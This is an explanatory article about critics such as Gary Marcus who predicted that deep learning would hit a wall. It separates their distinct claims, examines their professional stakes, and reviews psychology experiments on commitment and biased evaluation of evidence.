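# Critics who predicted that deep learning would hit a wall: how public commitment affects their reading of new evidence

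## What wall was predicted, and by whom?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. It has dominated the field since 2012, and for about as long a handful of well-known researchers and writers have argued that it would fall short of its promoters' hopes. The best-known version of the argument is that deep learning, or the practice of improving it by making it bigger, will hit a wall, after which it will stop yielding important gains. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the idea its slogan in 2022. Other critics, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the software engineer François Chollet, made their own predictions, some quite different from his. Several of these people have books, newsletters or companies tied to their position, so new evidence about AI also reflects on them.

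### Deep learning, language models and scaling

A neural network is a stack of layers made up of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function to the next layer. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers. Training uses examples with known answers. The network produces an output, a procedure called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and a small correction to every weight reduces the error slightly. This process repeats millions of times. According to Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the image-recognition network that set off the current wave in 2012 had 60 million weights and learned from roughly a million examples.

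A large language model (LLM) is a network that learns in this way to predict the next word of a text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) gives the sceptical view that the resulting model has learned only which word is likely to come next, so it produces "something that sounds like an answer to the question", which may or may not be accurate.

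Pure scaling means improving a model only by adding data, parameters (the weights) and computing power to its initial training. The case for it rests largely on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at the company OpenAI measured how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as training grows. They found a power law. With a model of suitable size for the budget, the loss L depends on computing power C roughly as

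L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and cutting it by another 11 percent requires ten times more again. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a finding that Marcus quoted in Fortune (2025). The scaling law included these diminishing returns from the start. Anyone who predicts a wall has to mean something more, either that loss will fall more slowly than the law predicts or that lower loss will stop bringing the abilities people want.

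### The 2022 essay

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus on 10 March 2022, more than eight months before the release of ChatGPT. He opened with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now" because machines would do better within five years. Marcus wrote that, six years later, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

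Marcus starts from the claim that deep learning is a technique for recognising patterns. He says it works well when new cases resemble the training data and mistakes do little harm, as when a phone finds a photograph of a rabbit, but badly on outliers. A Tesla in its self-driving mode failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. An image system labelled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper in front of it had "iPod" written on it. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a story in which a thirsty person with a cold has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

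Marcus thought more data would not fix this. He argued that Kaplan's team had measured how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension. He also argued that scaling laws were only observations that "might not hold forever", like Moore's law, the long trend in chip production that arguably slowed. He cited research from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 began to falter on truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that, on his reading, found bigger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. These comparisons are the essay's most important evidence, because a blunder by GPT-3 alone can't show whether larger models would also fail. But they covered only a few months of research.

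Marcus instead wanted neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, symbols or programs. A symbolic program handles symbols as algebra handles x and y, so a rule works for any value, familiar or not. His main example was a 2021 contest in NetHack, an old dungeon game, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1. He suspected that the symbolic program won because the game builds a new dungeon every time, which leaves a player little to memorise. He added that much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, that neural networks still struggled with arithmetic, and that nobody properly understood how they worked.

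Marcus's forecast is much more cautious than his title. He wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and is "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". His firmest prediction was that deep learning would turn out to have been "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI requires. He gave no date, model size or test score. If scaling did not make self-driving cars safe, he wrote, tens of billions of dollars could turn out to be wasted. He did not predict a wall for AI as a whole, and wrote that the growing interest in hybrid AI systems had made him optimistic about the field for the first time in 40 years.

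He also left open how much symbolic machinery makes a system a hybrid. The Nautilus essay classes AlphaGo as a hybrid because the Go-playing program combines neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. It also includes AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins. Many people would call both triumphs of deep learning. Without a clearer definition, either side can count a language model that writes and runs its own programs as support for its view.

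### Where the wording came from

Marcus had used the word "wall" four years earlier. His 2018 paper opens with a section headed "Is deep learning approaching a wall?", and he answers that it "may well be", much as he had anticipated in 2012. He then lists ten concerns about deep learning: it needs too much data, transfers poorly to altered tasks, has no natural way to handle nested structure such as clauses within clauses, struggles to infer what a text leaves unstated, is hard to inspect, makes little use of prior knowledge, cannot by itself tell cause from correlation, assumes a stable world, gives answers that nobody can fully trust, and is hard to engineer with.

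Marcus argued that many of these extend a single problem he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to return the number they were given, written in binary, and showed them only even numbers. The networks then handled some even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), they returned 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so during training the networks had never had to output a 1 in the last place. Adding more units and layers did not help. A person would see the rule at once and apply it to any number. Marcus called filling in between known examples interpolation and going beyond them extrapolation.

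A result on three-layer networks may not carry over to far larger ones. Marcus granted that his networks were simpler, but replied that newer ones kept failing in similar ways. In a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, for instance, inserting distracting sentences into passages cut the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering models from 75 to 36 percent.

In 2018 Marcus argued that deep learning was limited because real data are never infinite. He was not yet predicting a wall in scaling, and he allowed that with infinite data and infinite computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". By 2022 he was arguing against people who thought that enough of both was within reach. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many. In 2018 he compared it to a power screwdriver for people who also need hammers and wrenches, and in another article for Nautilus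 he called it "a terrific tool for some kinds of problems".

Marcus's 2012 New Yorker article, *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, is milder still. In it, he called deep learning "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He wrote that it lacked ways of representing causes, had no obvious way to perform logical inferences and would probably have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling". He compared it to a better ladder, which does not necessarily get you to the moon. That comparison leaves open the possibility of much further progress, so the article is less closely linked to the idea of a wall than his 2018 paper implies.

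In December 2017, Chollet said the field had "entered diminishing returns territory" on most problems where deep learning had transformed results, namely vision and speech. Marcus used this remark as the epigraph to his 2018 paper, but in an interview, Hoffmann's *'Not on the Best Path'*, he recalled coining the phrase "diminishing returns" in the 2022 essay.

### Four claims under one word

"Wall" has since covered at least four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

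One prediction is that **gains from pure scaling will fade**. It would count against this prediction if a series of models that differed only in the data, parameters and computing power of their initial training kept improving at the old rate on tasks people care about. Outsiders seldom see such a series. A new model usually comes with new training methods and tools too, so neither a much better product nor a disappointing one shows whether the prediction is right.

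Another prediction is that **pure scaling will not produce AGI** (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). Marcus later singled this out as the point of the 2022 essay, in a post on X that the site traeai reproduces. Only an AGI built by scaling alone would refute the prediction outright, and any lesser result is compatible with it. Since AGI has no agreed test, people could still dispute whether such a system qualified. Developers now combine scaling with other methods, so nobody may ever test scaling alone. In his forecasts for 2026, Marcus made a related prediction that is easier to check, that AGI would not arrive by any route in 2026 or 2027.

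A third claim is that **particular faults will persist**, above all invented facts and unreliable reasoning. This is worth testing as a claim about rates, which would fail if models, on fresh problems and in ordinary use, made these errors no more often than competent people doing the same work. If "persist" means only that such errors still happen, one bad answer a year would be enough to make it true. A narrower version of the claim is about how to fix the errors. "More training doesn't make things better necessarily," Brooks wrote in January 2026. He thought that boxing the model in with other mechanisms does help, and named coding assistants as a field where real progress had come from specialised models of this kind. If further training alone removed the errors, that would count against his view.

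The last claim is that **the business will collapse**. Marcus, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), traces his warnings to August 2023. He reasoned that companies using similar techniques on similar data could not protect a lead, and that price wars would wipe out profits. Ma, in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (2026), reports that Marcus used "wall" in this sense about the race among the largest cloud companies to amass computing power. Several years of profit from paying customers, without subsidies from investors or suppliers, would count against the claim. High share prices are weaker evidence, though Marcus admitted in November 2026 that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

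The comparison with airlines shows that this last claim depends only loosely on the technical ones, since airlines earn thin margins even though their planes fly. Marcus does connect them. TweakTown's *Expert warns AI improvements have plateaued, financial bubble pop incoming* quotes him arguing that the valuations rest largely on the notion that continued scaling will turn LLMs into AGI. If investors do believe that, a failure of scaling would hurt the companies, but a crash would not necessarily be evidence about scaling.

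### Who claimed which

Marcus has made all four claims at one time or another. Most of the other critics have made one or two.

Chollet, who wrote the neural-network library Keras and then joined Google, based the AGI claim on his own argument about generalization. In *The limitations of deep learning*, published on the Keras blog in July 2017, he argued that networks achieve only "local generalization", meaning that their output quickly stops making sense when new inputs differ even slightly from the training data. People, he wrote, are capable of "extreme generalization", adapting to situations they have never met with little or no new data. In a companion post, *The future of deep learning*, he expected the field to move on to models capable of abstraction and reasoning, so he foresaw a change of method rather than a general halt. In a chapter of his textbook, *The future of AI*, he grants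 that networks "scale really well", though one section is called "Scale isn't all you need".

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a competition around ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard. According to ARC Prize, progress towards AGI had stalled by that June because every notable system was a language model built purely on deep learning. In *ARC Prize Foundation* (2025), Knoop and Chollet wrote that many things remained easy for humans and hard for AI, and that future versions of the test would focus on closing that gap. Unlike the 2022 essay, their position comes with a measure that outsiders can track.

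Yann LeCun is harder to place, since he helped invent deep learning and, according to Marcus's *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, was among the famous people who ridiculed the 2022 essay. Three months after the essay appeared, LeCun published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which proposed a different architecture built around a learned model of the world. In February 2023 he described LLMs as an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. This is the AGI claim applied to language models, and he still defends deep learning in general.

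In a list of dated predictions published on 1 January 2018, Brooks wrote that the popular press would start running stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, and that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond it would emerge between 2023 and 2027. When a reader objected that deep learning was not going away, Brooks answered that he had meant the hype bubble and that the new techniques were "here to stay", so he was predicting a change of fashion rather than a wall. In November 2026, in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (2026), he credited neural networks and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, with "tremendous success after success". He compared them to steam power, which transformed the world for two centuries and then stopped driving new inventions. He thinks current methods may stall too but does not claim to know when, which makes his view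 hard to test.

Three others criticised AI in these years without predicting a wall:

- Ernest Davis reviewed commonsense reasoning with Marcus in 2015, using questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and the two tested GPT-3 in 2020. Both pieces of work document faults in the systems of the day.
- Emily Bender, a linguist, compared language models to "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The charge is that the models repeat a lot and understand little, which sets no limit on how well they may score.
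- Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, came closest. Her New York Times article of November 2018 had the title *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*. What she forecast, though, was that predictions of imminent human-level AI would fall short, as earlier ones had. That concerns timing.

Ed Zitron, who runs a public-relations firm and writes a newsletter, has focused almost entirely on the business claim. In *The Subprime AI Crisis* (September 2024), he argued that the technology industry depended on a product sold far below its cost, and that a crisis would follow.

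As of December 2026, language models work as agents, carrying out long series of steps alone or in teams, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof the same month that fixed the exponent of matrix multiplication, which researchers had sought for decades, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Models are still bad at inventing new training methods. The research group Epoch AI found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that one leading model achieved 15 percent of the gain from a recent human invention, and another 2 percent.

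## How did predicting a wall become part of a career?

Marcus had been criticising neural networks for a quarter of a century when he wrote the 2022 essay. His experiment with even numbers dates from 1997, and in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that human thought relies on symbolic rules that a purely neural model cannot capture. At the time this was a dispute among cognitive scientists that mattered to few people outside universities. He has since tied companies, books, a newsletter and a role in American politics to some version of the same view. All of these add to his reputational stake, meaning the standing, audience or income he would lose if people came to see his public predictions as failures.

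### Two companies and a book

Around 2014, Marcus and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering at Cambridge, founded the startup Geometric Intelligence. According to Metz (2016), in *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company*, it vowed to surpass the deep-learning systems of Google and Facebook but would not describe its own technology. Uber bought it in December 2016 for an undisclosed sum and made Marcus director of a new AI laboratory. The startup had reportedly never published research or offered a product, so Marinova (2016), in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've Never Heard Of*, attributed its value to its 15 staff. One of them, Jeff Clune, was a deep-learning researcher, so the company had not ruled out the method.

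By the end of 2017, before his 2018 paper, other people were introducing Marcus as a critic. He gave a seminar at MIT that November titled "Artificial General Intelligence: Why Aren't We There Yet?", and his hosts called him an "AI contrarian" in MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017).

In 2019 Marcus and Brooks founded Robust.AI with three others to give robots common sense. Crowe (2019) noted in *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots* that both men had written and spoken at length about the limits of current AI. In Axios' *Teaching bots how the world works* (2019), Marcus "carries the banner" for scientists who think a machine needs some prior knowledge of the world to navigate it. In October 2020 the company announced in the press release *Robust.AI Raises $22.5 Million* that it had raised that total, including a new round of $15 million. Marcus, then its chief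 executive, said at the time that the deep-learning-heavy approach many people favoured "often fails in the real world".

Here the criticism was also a sales argument, because an alternative is worth more when the usual method does badly. But a robotics company also has to deliver a product. If its robots fail in a warehouse, customers will return them whatever the founders think about neural networks, so the founders face consequences for being wrong that they wouldn't face if they only wrote essays.

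*Rebooting AI*, which Marcus wrote with Ernest Davis, also came out in 2019 and argued to a general audience against relying on deep learning. Not all his books make this argument. Penguin Random House's *Gary Marcus* page lists five, and the one it marks as a New York Times best seller, *Guitar Zero*, is about learning to play the guitar.

### The ridicule of 2022

The Nautilus essay turned a professional disagreement into a public quarrel. Marcus wrote in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* (November 2023) that thousands of people had mocked him on Twitter. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined in during April 2022, writing "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", as Marcus (2025) quotes him in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had the company's image generator illustrate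 the essay's title. It botched the lettering, which has amused Marcus ever since. The AI researcher Joscha Bach made a meme that Marcus thought was the funniest. On 7 May LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, wrote on Facebook that "cars with AI-powered driving assistance aren't hitting walls, or anything else either". Elon Musk was still sharing a meme on the theme in June 2024.

Marcus is the main chronicler of this episode and has told the story several times, but the posts were public, so readers can check the tone for themselves. The people laughing also had a stake, since Altman and Brockman ran a company that planned to train larger and larger models.

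Mockery of this kind makes it harder to concede later. Someone who corrects a mistake in front of neutral readers loses a little standing and may gain some for honesty, but Marcus would be publicly telling Altman that the joke had been fair. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, one commenter reported that Marcus admits mistakes, and is often happy to change his view, when people point them out without attacking him. That fits the idea that attacks make him less willing to concede. Another commenter had approached him in good faith three or four times and found the replies frustrating and, in that commenter's opinion, in bad faith, which suggests that friendliness doesn't always help. Marcus can also concede points while under attack. When the journalist Casey Newton published a critical essay on AI scepticism, aimed largely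 at him, Marcus responded with *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, in which he called the essay one of Newton's most poorly considered pieces but granted that some of it was "dead-on".

Ridicule also gives critics more reason to hold out, because being proved right after everyone laughed makes a much better story than being proved right after a polite exchange of papers. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that in 2022 "everybody dismissed me". In February 2025 he described the essay as the most ridiculed thing he had ever written, listed the ways events had borne it out, and ended by saying that it was his birthday and there was "no sweeter gift than vindication". That August, other people were circulating mock "apology forms" for his former detractors to fill in. Marcus wrote in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI* that he had not written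 the forms but found it hard to resist sharing them.

### The newsletter and Washington

The newsletter came out of the same dispute. Marcus conceived it in May 2022, by his own account on the day a DeepMind executive declared AGI as good as solved. He probably meant Nando de Freitas, who wrote that month, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

Marcus published 70 posts in 2023, his newsletter's first full year, or about six a month, going by the titles in his *Sitemap* (2023). Davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* counts 474 posts from May 2022 to March 2026, an average of ten a month. The newsletter directory Reletter, in *Marcus on AI*, listed 524 around June 2026. If the last two counts are comparable, he posted roughly every other day between March and June 2026.

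The front page of Marcus's newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, has listed more than 123,000 subscribers, though the date of that figure is unknown. Thousands of them pay, according to Reletter, although every issue is free. Paying readers therefore get no extra access and are giving money to support his continued work. Ball (2025) reported in *Publishing app Substack joins $1bn club* that about 50,000 publishers earn money on Substack, which hosts the newsletter, and that more than 50 publications take in over $1 million a year. Subscriber counts alone are not enough to determine where Marcus falls in that range.

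Marcus's political role began in May 2023, when he testified to the US Senate alongside Altman. Senator John Kennedy asked him for his three most important suggestions for AI legislation. His first was a review before release, like the Food and Drug Administration's for drugs, which he calls preflight checks. He published a book on policy, *Taming Silicon Valley*, in 2024. He has also written for Fortune, whose page *Gary Marcus* lists seven articles between June 2022 and May 2026, the latest about state AI bills.

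Marcus also still wants to build AI systems. His April 2025 post, *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason*, says that LLMs "are not the way" and, directly below that, advertises for "serious investors" to develop "alternative, more reliable approaches" (Marcus, 2025).

### What other critics have staked

LeCun has far more money at stake. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money. In an interview at the time, *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, he called the idea of extending language models to human-level intelligence "complete nonsense". AMI is meant to succeed where he thinks language models will fail. Nvidia, which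 sells chips used to train those models, is one of AMI's investors, so not every backer is betting against them.

Marcus himself has used this kind of argument about stakes against LeCun. In the post about Altman and the apology forms, he wrote that he strongly suspected a commercial reason for LeCun's turn against LLMs: ChatGPT had eclipsed Galactica, a language model that Meta had released and LeCun had promoted a couple of weeks earlier. Marcus also gave what he took to be LeCun's defence, that deep learning includes more than LLMs and that the title of the 2022 essay was too broad. The dates somewhat weaken Marcus's suspicion, because LeCun published his proposal for a different architecture in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. Galactica's failure therefore cannot have given him the idea, though it may have made his tone harsher.

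Chollet is publicly associated with both a test and a laboratory. ARC Prize runs the puzzle competition, and Ndea, the laboratory he and Mike Knoop founded in 2025, works on combining deep learning with program synthesis, meaning software that writes programs to fit examples. The test is useful only if there is some gap between people and machines to measure, but the gap can change because ARC Prize can publish harder puzzles. ARC Prize would also earn credit for recognising a system that solved its puzzles.

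Zitron's media business consists of a newsletter, a podcast called *Better Offline* and a public-relations firm. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, calls him the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen and finds that his forecasts have mostly failed. Luu also quotes the programmer Juho Snellman, who accuses Zitron of having "found a niche in anti-tech grift" and of writing for people who already agree. Zitron rejects the general charge in a Reddit comment that Luu reprints, complaining that people think he is "getting mad as a bit", insisting that his work is thorough and saying that he knows why he believes what he believes. Luu doubts that he means it. An outsider has no good way to judge his motives, but the argument about audiences applies even if he is entirely sincere.

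Emily Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and wrote a trade book, *The AI Con* (2025), with the sociologist Alex Hanna. The two also host Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that makes fun of inflated claims about AI. In the episode *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (September 2026), they criticized recent essays about superhuman AI by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, along with Altman's announcement that the Singularity had arrived. A podcast like this depends on grand statements by technology executives, and better models are unlikely to make those statements less common.

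### How an audience can reward a firm opinion

Luu borrows his explanation from the security researcher Michał Zalewski. Zalewski wrote that strong positions that leave no room for doubt build a following, while people who say the market could go either way get few television appearances. The attention then pushes the writer further in the same direction. Eventually the position is "no longer an opinion that can be changed" but "an identity, a personal brand".

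A clear position spreads better than a hedged one because editors can put it in a headline and readers can repeat it. People who agree with the writer subscribe and most of those who disagree drift away, so the audience comes to lean one way even if nobody plans it. (Luu passes on complaints from Reddit users that posting evidence of AI progress on Zitron's forum there gets them banned. If these second-hand reports are true, the bans would speed up the sorting.) The writer then sees which posts bring likes, new subscribers and invitations, and writes more of them. Meanwhile, journalists start to use the position as a job description. Kahn, the Fortune journalist who interviewed Marcus at a conference in Lisbon, captioned the photograph "deep learning skeptic" in *Generative A.I. is fun. Just don't assume it will lead to AGI* (2022). If the writer later has a change of mind, subscribers who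 came for the old view may leave at once, and the people who always disagreed have little reason to replace them.

A writer can sincerely believe everything they write and still get more encouragement for some beliefs than for others. Psychologists have run experiments on a separate question, whether a public commitment also changes how a person reads new evidence.

Zalewski's observation comes without measurements, and Marcus's record fits it only in part. Some of Marcus's 2023 titles are flat verdicts, such as "No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent". But he also published "AGI will not happen in your lifetime. Or will it?" and a piece on why driverless cars "might—or might not" be at the end of the road. He also wrote one post on ranked-choice voting, which does little to serve an audience that came for AI scepticism.

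Readers' likes give a second, rough check. The archive of *Marcus on AI* shows twelve posts from mid-October to about 10 November 2026. As Zalewski would expect, the fewest likes, 78, went to a post titled "Generative AI's make-or-break week?", with the tentative subtitle "we may know a lot more, soon". The most, 466, went to a report on meeting Pope Leo XIV. A post about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, got 445, and one about AI agents attacking American banks got 342. So his readers rewarded fame, scandal and danger, and none of the twelve titles is about deep learning reaching a technical limit. Twelve posts is a very small sample, though, and the newest had been up for only a day. A proper test would use the writer's private figures to compare cancellations after a concession with cancellations in ordinary weeks.

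Marcus held his view of neural networks two decades before he had a newsletter, so its readers cannot have given him the opinion. They may, however, have made it harder for him to soften.

Optimists also answer to audiences. Luu notes that admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite 86 percent accuracy for a set of his predictions, while Luu's own count for the same set was 7 percent. Among pessimists, Luu looked up the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* in 1968. In 2015, long after the famines were supposed to have happened, Ehrlich said that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". He is one famous case, but his career shows that a public figure can go decades without conceding and keep a platform.

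### What a concession would cost

If Marcus announced tomorrow that he had been wrong and that larger language models would lead to AGI by themselves, much of what he has built would survive. Uber bought Geometric Intelligence ten years ago, and that sale would stand. He would still be a professor emeritus at New York University. Other people now run Robust.AI, and its success depends on its robots. His 2019 book has probably already earned most of what it ever will.

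His standing in the debate over regulation might even improve. In late September 2026, after technology executives met President Trump amid worries about models escaping control, he was the guest in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A few days later, he warned of deaths in Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026). Neither argument depends on AI having stopped improving, and preflight checks make more sense for a powerful technology than for a weak one. But he would lose some distinctiveness, because far more people want AI regulated than are famous for having said that scaling would not be enough.

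The search for investors would suffer most if Marcus gave up his technical prediction, because nobody would fund an alternative to language models from a founder who had just said that no alternative was necessary. The newsletter lies somewhere in between. Most of the twelve posts from that autumn are about markets, companies and the people who run them, so at this point giving up the prediction that the business will collapse would probably hurt Marcus more than giving up the technical one.

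The same exercise gives different results for the others. LeCun would have to tell investors who had just given him a billion dollars that AMI's premise was mistaken, which is a very strong financial deterrent. But he would remain one of the inventors of deep learning, and AMI gives him a way to prove his point by building something. Chollet could accept that scaling had gone further than he expected and keep the competition running, though Ndea would need a new purpose. Zitron's newsletter and podcast depend on AI being a bad business, but his public-relations firm does not. Bender would keep her professorship either way, but she and Hanna would have trouble promoting a book called *The AI Con* if they decided that the technology mostly worked as advertised.

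A smaller admission harms a critic much less than a complete reversal would. In the birthday post of February 2025, Marcus acknowledged that his 2022 essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's research assistant, might work. *AI Skeptic Gary Marcus Endorses Claude Code* reports that in the spring of 2026 he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the biggest advance since LLMs. Neither remark did him visible harm. Thousands of readers were still paying that June, and broadcasters were still calling him in the autumn. But Claude Code surrounds a language model with conventional software, so he could praise it and still maintain that neural networks alone will never be enough.

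## Does public commitment change how people read evidence?

Psychologists have studied commitment in the laboratory since the 1950s. Most of their experiments used students in low-stakes sessions of about an hour, conditions very different from those of a critic with a book, a newsletter and ten years of quotations to defend. Some of the best-known results also failed to replicate. The remaining results suggest that people tend to defend a position harder once they have to answer for it, and that they judge unwelcome evidence more strictly whether or not anyone is watching.

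### Writing a judgment down

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard tested whether commitment helps people resist a group, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences Upon Individual Judgment*. They asked 101 New York University students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but the other participants were either working for the experimenters or made up, and they all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of every 18 rounds. Each student completed two series of 18 rounds, and so had 24 chances to repeat the group's error.

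Some students wrote down their own answer before they saw anyone else's. Among those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, the average number of errors depended heavily on what they wrote on:

| What the student did first | Errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and wiped it clean after each round | 3.90 |
| Wrote on unsigned paper, to throw away later | 1.37 |
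| Wrote on signed paper, to hand in | 1.38 |

Signing the paper made no difference. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students felt others might see anything they wrote and could not erase, so even the unsigned paper seemed public. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and each of these groups had only 11 to 13 students.

Commitment made these students more accurate because their first judgments were correct and the crowd was wrong. If a critic of AI was right to begin with, a public commitment could similarly help them keep a sound judgment despite fashion and ridicule. The experiment gave students no new facts about the lines, only other people's opinions, so it can't show how commitment affects someone whose first judgment was mistaken.

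Team spirit increased errors more than commitment could reduce them. When Deutsch and Gerard offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest mistakes, students who had written nothing made 12.47 errors on average, about twice as many as without the prize. They went along with their supposed teammates even though this hurt the team's chances of winning.

### Staying with a failing choice

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked business students to imagine that they ran a company's finances. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for development, while others learned that somebody else had already chosen. Staw then showed them five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and gave them another $20 million to divide. Students who had picked the division themselves and watched it fail gave it about $13 million. The other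 groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Psychologists call the tendency to invest more in one's own failing choice escalation of commitment.

The result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. However, the team left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice. That step may matter if putting a judgment in writing is what commits people to it, as the experiment with the lines suggests.

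A larger replication from 2025, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, had 400 participants and more mixed results. Participants gave a failing division $8.41 million if they had chosen it themselves and $6.99 million if they had not. For a successful division, the figures were $11.49 million and $9.02 million. So people favoured their own choices, but they gave less after failure than after success, and they also favoured their own choices less after failure. This looks like ordinary attachment rather than Staw's pattern of investing more after a loss.

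Attachment of this kind can still be harmful. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), people reinvested more after their own initial decisions than after a computer's, even when they knew that the computer had made the best possible choice. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) found in an economics experiment that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they were responsible for the investment. A further problem with applying these findings to critics is that critics face the same decision every time a new model comes out, while most research on escalation, according to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, has looked at a single decision.

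One reason people stay the course is that others think better of them for it. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) described a chief executive who had completed 90 percent of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Readers thought he had more integrity if he finished the product than if he abandoned it, but they did not clearly rate him as more able. In a second experiment, participants could send real money to a stranger, who would receive three times the amount and could return some of it. They sent 60 percent of their money when they believed the stranger had chosen to finish the product, and 47 percent when they believed the stranger had chosen to stop.

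The trust had some basis, since people who escalated later returned slightly more money than people who did not. But participants were no more likely to escalate when they knew someone would see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed the expectations of others long before the experiment. If so, a critic could feel pressure to be consistent without thinking about subscribers, and an observer might find no difference between the critic's public and private behaviour.

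### How people weigh unwelcome evidence

People's opinions affect how they read evidence even when they have nothing to lose by being wrong. For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies of whether executions deter murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters had invented the results and swapped them for half of the students, so the same method produced a welcome result for some students and an unwelcome one for others.

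Both camps judged the study that supported their view to be more convincing and better conducted. The experiment is persuasive because it swapped the results. Any single complaint about a study's method may be fair, so a double standard is visible only when people rate the same method differently depending on its results.

Lord and colleagues also reported that mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart, but later studies have given this finding weaker support. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguished people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who moved from a neutral view to a moderate one, and found that genuine polarization was infrequent. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments and found no evidence that unwelcome information pushes people away from the view it supports. On the whole, people seem to move toward the view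 that the evidence supports, but not very far.

The extra scrutiny has better support. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, produced more rebuttals and then judged those arguments weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found similar results for arguments about affirmative action and gun control. When participants could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose their own side's, and views hardened most among people who had started with the strongest opinions.

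It is reasonable to check a result more carefully when it contradicts a well-supported belief, because such a result is more likely to come from a mistake than one that fits the belief. Physicists would be right to inspect the cables before accepting that a particle had travelled faster than light. But it is unreasonable to accept a welcome result from a method one would otherwise reject as weak.

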